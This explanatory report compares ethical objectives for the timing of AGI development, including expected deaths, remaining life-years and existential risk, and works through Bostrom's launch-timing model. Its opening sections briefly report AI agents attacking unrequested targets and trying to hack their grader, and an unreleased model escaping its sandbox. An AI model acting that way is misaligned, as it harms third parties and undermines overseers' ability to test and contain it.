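# Competing ethical objectives for guiding AGI development

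## The decisions at stake and the terms used to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and the people who run, regulate or oppose those companies disagree about whether they should. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely an advanced AI system is to escape human control, and partly about aims. Someone who wants as few people as possible to die in the coming decades and someone who wants humanity to last for millions of years can agree on every probability and still favour opposite policies.

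An objective is a rule that ranks options by a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the number of deaths or the chance that civilisation survives. AI researchers also use the word for the quantity that a system learns to maximise during training. This report covers only the aims of people who make decisions about AGI: company executives, legislators, heads of government and the public they answer to.

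An AI system's goals can differ from its developer's aims. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Researchers call this kind of failure misalignment, and it can make a launch go wrong whatever objective the developer is pursuing.

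### Whether, when and into what kind of world

The most basic choice is whether to build AGI at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that a ban would also be dangerous, because without superintelligence some 170,000 people die every day and other new technologies threaten humanity. Amodei also worries that deciding not to build AGI may leave AI to authoritarian governments. The line between "never" and "much later" is blurry, since by Bostrom's reading even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

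That leads to the choice of when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, which lowers the launch risk, the probability that launching AGI at a given time causes the catastrophe under discussion. But people keep dying in the meantime. Background mortality, the yearly rate of death from causes other than AGI, is about 62 million people, or 170,000 a day. Humanity also faces a background existential hazard, the yearly probability that something other than AGI, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes it out or permanently ruins its prospects. How long a wait is worthwhile depends on how fast the launch risk falls, how fast these harms accumulate, and which of them one counts.

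Bostrom models the launch of AGI as a single event because this makes the trade-off easier to see, though he grants that it may instead be a series of gradual improvements and releases. He also separates the date when developers reach AGI from the date when they fully deploy it. For example, a company could build the system quickly and then hold it back for further tests.

The remaining choice is what kind of world to launch AGI into, including who controls the systems, who shares in the wealth, and whether artificial minds get any protection. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, treat questions like these as part of AI policy alongside safety, and they show why nobody can settle them separately from timing. If developers race to be first, they may spend less on safety research and refuse to wait for tests, so a more competitive world also means a higher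 launch risk. The stakes are greater if AGI brings about lock-in, after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard to change. A launch controlled by one dictator and a launch under a broad international agreement could carry the same risk of killing everyone but lead to very different societies for centuries afterwards.

### The 2026 dispute over pace

By late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, as the commentator thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment.

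In September Amodei called for slower gains in AI capability, arguing that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei notes that a White House accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and he welcomes its moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. At the start of December people were still arguing over how far to slow down. Anthropic had promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar instead wanted a permanent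 ban on superintelligence and had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to enact one, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. OpenAI's leaders, in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

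### Expected value

Nobody knows how a launch would turn out, so anyone with an objective needs a way to rank gambles. The usual way is to compare their expected values. A gamble's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a health authority can release an untested treatment. There is a 90% chance that it saves 1,000 people who would otherwise die, and a 10% chance that it kills 5,000 people who would otherwise live. If each life saved counts as plus one and each life lost as minus one, the expected value of releasing it is

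0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 400 lives.

Doing nothing scores zero, so an authority that cares only about the expected number of deaths should release the treatment. Now suppose that the 1,000 patients are very old and have five years left each, while the 5,000 possible victims have 40 years left each. Counted in years of life, the expected value is

0.9 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 200,000 = −15,500 years,

and the authority should keep the treatment off the market. The probabilities have not changed, and neither has anything that would happen to anyone. Only the quantity counted is different.

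Under expected value, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth is exactly as bad as the certain death of 80 million. Some people find this hard to accept, and anyone who thinks the gamble with everyone's life is worse needs another rule for ranking risks. The probabilities are also a matter of judgement, because nobody has launched a superintelligence before.

Amodei instead objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. He is right, but this is not an objection to expected value itself. A careful launch and a careless launch are separate options, each with its own probabilities, so an expected value comparison should not treat "launch" or "do not launch" as a single option.

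### Four distinctions

**Deaths, life-years and lives.** A count of deaths weights every death equally, regardless of age. A life-year is one year of one person's life, so a count of life-years gives more weight to deaths that take away more years. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also weights each year by how good it is, so a year of severe illness might count for half as much as a year in good health. The choice of unit matters a great deal for AGI. Bostrom argues that success could lengthen the lives of people now alive so much that even a high risk of everyone dying would be worth taking for them.

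Counting lives is different again, because it includes everyone who ever lives, even people who do not exist yet. If every couple on Earth decided tomorrow to have no children, the decision itself would kill nobody, but billions of possible lives would never begin.

**Extinction and existential catastrophe.** Extinction is the end of the human species, from any cause. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been, and existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a disaster is existential. A pandemic that killed four billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt and humanity eventually did as well as it would have otherwise. A permanent world dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe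 even if it killed comparatively few people.

People who agree that extinction would be terrible can disagree about why. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves. On the further-loss view, it is also bad because of everything that can no longer happen once humanity is gone. The childless world illustrates the difference. Someone who holds the equivalence view would worry about the hardship of the last generation, which would grow old with no one younger to look after it. Someone who holds the further-loss view would also regret that there was a last generation at all.

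**Person-affecting and impersonal views.** On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. In arguments about AGI, this usually means people now alive, because a launch would disrupt so many lives that it would change who has children with whom and when, so few people in later generations would exist whatever we decided. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who would exist only because of our choice also count.

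Bostrom and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between two hopes for superintelligence. The first is that life originating on Earth eventually reaches its full potential, and the second is that progress comes soon enough for people alive today to enjoy some of the benefits. How much weight each hope deserves depends on a person's values. A fifty-year delay that removed most of the launch risk would be very short compared with a future that might last millions of years, but a woman of sixty would almost certainly die before any AGI-driven medicine arrived.

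A writer's choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views can settle much of the conclusion in advance. Bostrom states that his 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out his concern for future generations, even though he is one of the existing people whose interests it is supposed to cover.

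**Objectives and constraints.** A constraint forbids some options regardless of what they would achieve. With an objective alone, a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Someone who also accepts a constraint first rules out the forbidden options, then applies the objective to the rest. Häggström's demand that most of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence would be a constraint if he held to it regardless of the benefits. He would then reject building it without that consent, even if doing so had the highest expected value.

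Some fixed rules are means to an objective rather than constraints in this sense. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example. It forbids a certain use of a new model for a certain time, but Amodei defends speed limits as a way to keep AI development safe. If a rule's supporters would drop it in a case where breaking it clearly did more good, they are treating it as a means to an objective.

### The main objectives

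Public statements of purpose usually mix several aims. Bostrom and colleagues sketch an ideal that takes in a widely appealing future, the fulfilment of humanity's potential and consideration for beings of all kinds. OpenAI's leaders write that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people should stay in control of the future. Few readers would reject either statement, but neither tells a decision-maker what to give up when its parts conflict, for example when a delay would protect future generations at the expense of people who are ill today. Four narrower objectives give more definite answers:

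- Minimising expected deaths means choosing the option with the lowest expected number of deaths over some stated period.
- Maximising the remaining life and welfare of people now alive means adding up the years they can expect to live, usually with a weight for the quality of each year.
- Reducing existential risk means choosing the option with the lowest probability of existential catastrophe, an aim that Bostrom turned into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.
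- Maximising the value of the future means comparing whole futures by how much good they contain, so that a future in which humanity survives but lives badly can rank far below one in which it flourishes.

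## Minimising expected deaths

Both sides of the AGI debate appeal to minimising deaths, which sounds like the least controversial of the four objectives. People who want to slow down point to the billions who would die if an AI system wiped out humanity, and those who want to move fast point to everyone who dies of disease and old age while the world waits. The objective doesn't rank any options until someone specifies whose deaths count and over what period. Depending on the answers, minimising deaths could make extinction the worst possible outcome or a good one.

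### Deaths over all time

The simplest version of this objective counts every death from now on. Everyone who is born eventually dies, so each birth adds one death to the total. If nobody had another child, the total would stop at about 8.2 billion, the number of people now alive. Otherwise, it would keep growing for as long as humanity lasts. Minimising the total would therefore require that nobody is ever born again.

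This person might even welcome extinction. A disaster that killed everyone today would cause 8.2 billion deaths, but all of those people will die eventually anyway, and the disaster would prevent the deaths of everyone who would otherwise be born later. If humanity survives and people keep dying at the present rate of 62 million a year, then after about 132 years more people will have died than if humanity had gone extinct today.

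People who talk about saving lives with AGI want people to go on living. Minimising expected deaths is a different goal, because the number of deaths does not measure whether people go on living.

Life extension would not solve the problem. In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At a constant rate in that range, people could expect to live for about another 1,400 years. They would still die, though. With a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,400, a population of 8.2 billion would have

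8.2 billion ÷ 1,400 ≈ 5.9 million deaths a year.

If births kept the population constant, total deaths would reach 8.2 billion after 1,400 years instead of 132 years. Bostrom considers his assumption conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many deaths from infections, accidents and suicide. But as long as people keep having children and the death rate stays above zero, total deaths will eventually pass 8.2 billion.

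### Deaths within a fixed period

An obvious fix is to count only deaths before some date, for example 30 years from now. At the present rate, just under 1.9 billion people would die in that time, so extinction is once again by far the worst outcome. The preference for no births almost disappears too, since most children born in the next 30 years will still be alive when the period ends. The fix only works if the period is short enough. If it were 200 years, extinction today would again result in fewer deaths than continuing without AGI.

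With a fixed period, we can calculate how much safer a year's delay must make AGI to justify the deaths during that year. The calculation is this report's own and uses Bostrom's figure for daily deaths. It favours an early launch by assuming that a successful launch ends all deaths at once and a failed one kills everyone at once. It also assumes that births keep the population constant.

The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.75% of humanity. Call this share *m*. Let *p* be the risk of extinction if developers launch AGI now, and let *d* be the amount by which a year of safety work lowers that risk. As a share of humanity, expected deaths are

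- *p* if developers launch now, and
- *m* + (*p* − *d*) if they wait a year.

Waiting leads to fewer expected deaths when *d* is greater than *m*, so a year's delay reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk falls from 10% to 9%, waiting prevents 82 million expected deaths but allows 62 million. If the risk falls only to 9.5%, waiting prevents 41 million, which is fewer than it allows. The starting risk *p* does not affect the comparison, so a fall from 60% to 59% prevents as many expected deaths as a fall from 2% to 1%.

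The starting level of risk does matter to someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today. If the launch risk is 50%, half of those who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. The wait then causes half as many extra deaths, and the break-even falls to about 0.38 points.

The break-even also falls if AGI cannot prevent every death. The table gives approximate figures for a low launch risk.

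| What a successful launch does | Deaths due to a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ends all deaths | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| Lowers the death rate to 1 in 1,400 | 56 million | 0.68 points |
| Prevents half of deaths | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| Prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 0.08 points |

Slow progress after the launch can lower the figure further, depending on when the count stops. Suppose that deaths fall steadily to zero over the ten years after a successful launch. A year's delay then adds about 28 million deaths over the next five years, for a break-even of 0.34 points. Over 30 years it adds roughly the full 62 million, because the delay pushes the whole decline back by a year. If AGI instead has no effect on deaths for ten years and then ends them all, the delay adds no deaths to a ten-year count, so even the smallest gain in safety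 would justify it.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that killing people in a failed launch is no worse than letting the same number die while waiting, which many people would dispute.

### Premature and preventable deaths

Another repair is to count only premature deaths, which health statisticians often define as deaths before 75. Someone who is born next year and dies at 90 then adds nothing to the count. This is closer to how most people think about death, since few would call a peaceful death at 95 a failure of policy.

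Counting only premature deaths does not fully remove the preference for no births. Every child has some chance of dying young, so the surest way to prevent premature deaths in the next generation is still to have no next generation. Avoiding this requires counting only people who already exist or will exist anyway, which is a separate decision from where to draw the line on age.

An age limit also removes much of the case for launching AGI early. If deaths after 75 do not count, neither does curing an 80-year-old of Alzheimer's disease. If half of all deaths came after the limit, the break-even point for a year's delay would roughly halve. The limit would also soon look odd if AGI succeeded, because a death at 300 would be very premature in a population with a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

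The number of preventable deaths depends on the medicine available. Doctors cannot prevent most deaths from old age today. Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to youthful health, and with these doctors could prevent nearly all such deaths. Counting only the deaths that today's medicine can prevent gives AGI almost no credit for its greatest promised benefit, but assuming future medicine leads back to counting all 62 million deaths a year.

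### Age and postponed deaths

Someone who minimises deaths over the next year counts every death equally, so they must prefer a treatment that saves 1,001 people in their nineties to one that saves 1,000 newborns. Counting only deaths before age 75 would reverse that choice, but it would still treat the deaths of a five-year-old and a 74-year-old as equally bad.

Fixed periods also create a problem by treating a postponed death as an avoided one. Suppose the count stops at the end of 2036 and a new drug moves a man's death from November 2036 to February 2037. This counts as one death avoided, the same as a therapy that gives him another thousand years. Moving his death from March to November 2036 would not change the count, although he would gain eight months rather than three.

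The same flaw appears when this objective is used to assess a pause. In the comments under Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a pause would be worthwhile even if it only delayed an AI catastrophe by five years, because people with ten years left would then get fifteen. A count of deaths over the next 50 years would give this delay no value, since the same people die either way. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards faster AI development, replied that he would agree if the threat were an asteroid, but that AI may also lengthen people's lives, so a delay could lose them years as well as gain them years. Both were weighing years of life rather than numbers of deaths. Their exchange also bears on whether extinction is bad for any reason beyond bringing everyone's death forward.

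### How much risk a year's delay is worth

Grace argued that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. In her view, people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to slow it down disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. Several commenters thought the two groups also disagree about values, and tried to quantify the difference.

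Logan Riggs used much the same reasoning as the break-even calculation above. About 1% of people die each year, he wrote, so delaying AGI by a year is worth it only if the delay cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by at least 1 percentage point. He put that probability at about 10%, so a delay could be worthwhile. Someone who put it below 1% would have no reason to wait. Riggs counted everyone now alive equally. He noted that people who cared mostly about their own young children would accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.1 percentage points, or possibly even 0.02, because young children are so unlikely to die in any given year.

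*Saying the quiet part out loud*, an earlier LessWrong post, takes this kind of partiality much further. Its author wants AGI to arrive at the last possible moment that still saves them and their loved ones, so the preferred date depends on life expectancy. A healthy family of thirty-year-olds could wait decades, but someone whose parents are in their eighties could not. The author accepts that this would set age groups against each other, and that nobody could fairly compensate the people who died before the agreed date. One commenter answered that most decent people would give up their own lives to save their civilisation. Another objected that if AGI is coming soon anyway, people improve their own chances more by making it safe than by hastening it.

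Michael Dickens, by contrast, objected that Riggs's figure was too high. He pointed out that a year's delay needs to improve safety by a full percentage point only if people not yet born do not matter at all. Riggs agreed that counting them would drastically lower the figure.

For people who count only deaths, the size of the launch risk and the effect of a pause matter most. Barnett estimated a roughly 4% chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years, and he doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. He thought safety researchers learn mostly from systems in real use, so a pause would cut off their feedback. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that a two-year pause at the right moment would cut the risk of a hostile AI takeover by around a half, or perhaps a third. He would pause only growth in general capability, at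 about the point where AI systems can do all safety research themselves, and let companies keep deploying existing systems.

Whether a two-year pause would save lives on balance depends heavily on this disagreement. The pause would lead to the deaths of at most 1.5% of humanity. Halving Barnett's 4% risk would save 2% in expectation, so even he should support a pause that worked as well as Greenblatt hopes. Cutting it by a third would save only 1.3%, which is not quite enough. Greenblatt thought a takeover about 30% likely and guessed that it would kill half of humanity on average, so the expected deaths are 15% of humanity. On those numbers, cutting the risk by a third would save 5%, more than three times the deaths from the pause. Grace's point holds up well here, because Barnett and Greenblatt would still disagree about facts even if both wanted only to minimise deaths.

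Greenblatt described himself as mostly concerned with the long-term future, and he would accept a year's delay if it cut existential risk by just 0.1 percentage points. He set the threshold even that high partly because a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic could strike during the delay and leave AGI to be developed under a worse government. If deaths were the only downside of delay, he would accept a cut of 0.002 percentage points, several hundred times less than the break-even for someone who counts only deaths.

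Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at first thought Greenblatt's figure of 0.1 percentage points was far too high. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed that society would tolerate closer to 0.01%. After Greenblatt explained that his figure included dangers such as war, Habryka agreed that it made sense.

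Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 point. He argued that people show what they value by what they pay for, and they spend far more on healthcare than on preventing human extinction. Greenblatt replied that by this test people hardly mind dying of old age either, because they spend even less on research into ageing. Barnett answered that much of ordinary medicine in effect treats ageing under other names, and Greenblatt partly conceded the point. But health budgets are weak evidence for either side, because they depend on which treatments exist, and no government has ever asked voters to trade a year of medical progress against a small risk of extinction.

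Habryka raised a different objection later in 2025, in the comments on a post by Nate Soares. Soares, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), had urged people who fear AI to say so bluntly. The discussion turned to whether extinction is much worse than the deaths of eight billion people, and Habryka criticised those who would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 1%. Anyone who acted on this consistently, he argued, would accept at least a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster AI. Humanity would then probably die out within a century, since its chance of surviving 100 such years is

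0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Another commenter replied that nobody needs to keep gambling like this. People who want as many people alive today as possible to live very long lives face the danger of AGI once, and will probably never face a similar trade-off again.

This reply is right about a single launch. The rule accepts up to 1% of extra risk to avoid a year's wait, but it does not commit anyone to a 1% risk of extinction each year. Suppose the launch risk is 10% today and safety work would lower it to 7% after one year, 5.5% after two and 5% after three. Someone who follows the rule waits two years, because each of those years cuts the risk by more than a percentage point, and then launches once at 5.5%. After a successful launch, the same person would be far more cautious about later technologies. With a death rate of 1 in 1,400, at most 0.07% of humanity would die during a year's delay,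 so launching a year sooner would no longer justify even a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk. Habryka's objection would be stronger if people faced a series of such gambles, all expected to end death, and none of them did.

But he also argued that if only people now alive matter, a 50% risk of extinction would be worth taking to avoid a delay of several decades. He supported this with a table from ChatGPT in which about half of today's population dies within 30 years. That would require an average of more than 130 million deaths a year, over twice the present number. Even allowing for an ageing population, the table probably greatly overstates how many people now alive would die during a long delay.

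One participant in the thread questioned whether AGI is the best way to prevent these deaths. He estimated that the AI industry was then spending around $200 billion a year on research, compared with far less than $10 billion for longevity research, and said that moving the money to longevity would carry almost no risk of extinction. Habryka doubted that this would work as well, because humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. If Habryka is wrong, delaying AGI leads to fewer deaths than the break-even implies, since other medicine would save some of the people AGI would have saved.

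The commenter who answered Habryka's objection about repeated gambles thought that, given his own estimates of the danger, even a 1% threshold would probably justify spending about ten years with AI systems no more capable than top human experts before building anything far beyond them. He put the chance that the world would be anywhere near that cautious at about 7%.

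## Maximising the remaining life and welfare of people alive today

This objective adds up the years that people alive today can expect to live, with or without weighting them for quality. Unlike a count of deaths, this total reflects how long a death is postponed. Bostrom's 2026 working paper is the most detailed attempt to apply this objective to AGI, and it often favours launching fairly soon.

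### Surgery and the go/no-go model

Bostrom compares building AGI to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that writers who fear AGI often make. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. The operation carries a much larger risk of death during surgery, but success would bring many more years in better health. The decision to operate depends on the odds and on how good life would be afterwards, while the best timing depends on whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available and how long the patient can safely wait.

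As the surgery analogy implies, refusing AGI would also lead to deaths. But a patient who dies in surgery leaves behind a family and a society, while a failed AGI launch could leave no survivors. An objective that counts only the remaining years of people alive today gives no weight to that difference.

The simplest version of the model offers two options: launch now or never launch. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age of about 30 from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. With it, they have 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

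(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average, and that still beats 40.

The general condition allows for other lifespans and for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now then beats never launching if the launch risk is below

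1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The fraction is the value of the life people already have divided by the value of the life they could have after AGI. If life after AGI were twice as good as well as 35 times as long, the limit would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. Its length matters far more. If AGI added 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good.

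### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the most realistic option, which is to launch later, when AGI is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a constant share of the remaining launch risk each year. If the risk today is *p*₀, the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* measures the speed of safety progress. A fall of 10% a year, for example from 50% to 45%, means that *r* is about 0.105. Expected remaining life is then

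E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and then by the 1,400 years they would gain. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years.

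The formula implies that developers should launch AGI once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). The numerator is how much a successful launch would lower the yearly death rate, so a bigger medical benefit justifies a bigger risk. Faster safety progress (a higher *r*) lowers the acceptable risk, because another year of waiting then reduces the risk more. The logarithm in the formula for *t*\* measures how far today's risk is above the acceptable level, and dividing it by *r* gives the number of years to wait. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already acceptable and the best time to launch is now.

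The formula gives these waits, in years:

| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. A short wait removes most of the risk if progress is fast, while slow progress reduces it so little that people do better to take the risk while they are still alive. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the optimal choice in the model is to launch today. If the risk falls by 5% a year, it is to wait almost nine years, when the risk will have fallen to 32%.

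This objective counts years of life, but its rule is almost the same as the break-even for deaths among people now alive. Life after a successful launch would be so long that an 80-year-old who dies before the launch loses about 1,400 years, as does a child. Counting years therefore favours the young much less here than it usually does.

### A death rate three times too high

The two rules give different answers in practice because Bostrom uses a much higher death rate. His constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, starting immediately, whereas his own figure for daily deaths implies about 0.75%.

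Both numbers can describe the same population. People alive today may well have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. Assuming a constant death rate moves many of those deaths earlier, so that 22% of today's population would die in the next ten years, when the true figure is probably below 10%.

This makes no difference to the 97% limit, which depends only on average remaining life. It makes a big difference to the case for haste, since the cost of a short delay is the number of people who die during it. Suppose instead that the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises by nearly 4% a year as today's population ages. Average remaining life is still 40 years. Solving the timing problem again with this rate, and keeping everything else as Bostrom has it, gives much longer waits:

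| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 17.2 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24.5 | 23.0 | 18.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait rises from eight months to more than eight years, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 8%. The arguments for launching eventually, and for waiting only briefly if safety work is very fast, still hold. But several of the model's recommendations to launch immediately depend on an assumption that triples the number of people dying now.

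With a realistic death rate, the best launch date also depends on when "today" is. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Today's population does best if the launch happens in 15 years, when the risk is about 10%. But by then the oldest will have died and many children will have been born, so the death rate of the people then alive may still be about 0.75%. A government that counted everyone alive in that year would want to wait another five years, until the risk was 6%. Bostrom mentions a similar danger in a footnote: if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, each new group may find its own reasons to wait.

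### Impatience, quality and caution

So far a year of life has counted the same whether it comes next year or in the year 3000. Bostrom also tries discount rates, which make later years count for less. At his middle rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. Most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so together they are worth only about 33 years lived now, compared with 18 for the ordinary 40. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%.

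Discounting therefore cuts the 97% figure by more than half but affects timing less. With the original death rate and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, it lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

A better quality of life after AGI, by contrast, shortens the wait. In this example, the wait falls to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good as today's, and to 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. It can't fall below about 3.6 years, however good life becomes, because even an unlimited benefit is worth a delay that makes people more likely to receive it. A large enough gain in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people then want the better life to begin sooner.

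Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics research. Doubling a person's remaining life then multiplies its value by only 1.67, so they would refuse the coin toss. Without discounting, this risk aversion lowers the go/no-go limit from 97% to about 93%. Bostrom finds that it makes waits longer but doesn't change the overall pattern of his results.

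That result may reflect the curvature used more than people's actual preferences. The studies behind the curvature cover ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how much someone who values a 10th extra year would value a 900th.

### Pausing late and testing

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic too. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, since researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can examine it, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with safety work. He assumes this stage begins with a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier moderate pace, and a long period of little progress.

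On these assumptions, the best plan usually includes a pause of some months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner than planned, so that the most productive period of safety work starts while more people are alive to benefit. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on safety progress really speeding up once AGI is built, and on developers pausing to use it. If they rush to AGI and competition then forces them to deploy at once, they lose time for safety work both before and after AGI is built.

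A long pause would be more dangerous if systems close to AGI made war or engineered pandemics more likely, and less harmful if medicine improved in the meantime.

Tests can help developers decide when to end the pause. In a further model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. By the first test, the developers' average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

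These weak tests can expose a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the outcome, because developers can launch early after several passes and hold back after failures, which a launch date fixed in advance would not allow. Bostrom stresses that the benefit disappears if the people in charge are unwilling to act on the results.

He also warns that a model in which the date can be chosen freely is a poor guide to real pauses. A leading company could use its lead to work on safety, but that pause would end when its rivals caught up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might push the work into military programmes or to less careful countries. A strict worldwide ban could become permanent. Computer hardware might also keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. For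 these reasons he does not present his results as policy recommendations.

### Old and young, sick and well

Averaging over eight billion people hides a sharp conflict of interest between young and old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. Unless AGI also makes life better, they gain nothing by launching this year instead of next, so any fall in the launch risk is worth waiting for. By the same rule, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of about 36% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

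Illness and poverty, like old age, give people a purely self-interested reason to favour an earlier AGI launch. People whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view makes the best delay to AGI shorter, because it gives extra weight to the people whom waiting would harm most. The argument extends to people in poor countries because, he finds, they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

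It is less clear whether old people are worse off than young ones, because they have less time ahead of them but have already had more life. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he sees no reason to prefer the 10-year-old just for having lived less.

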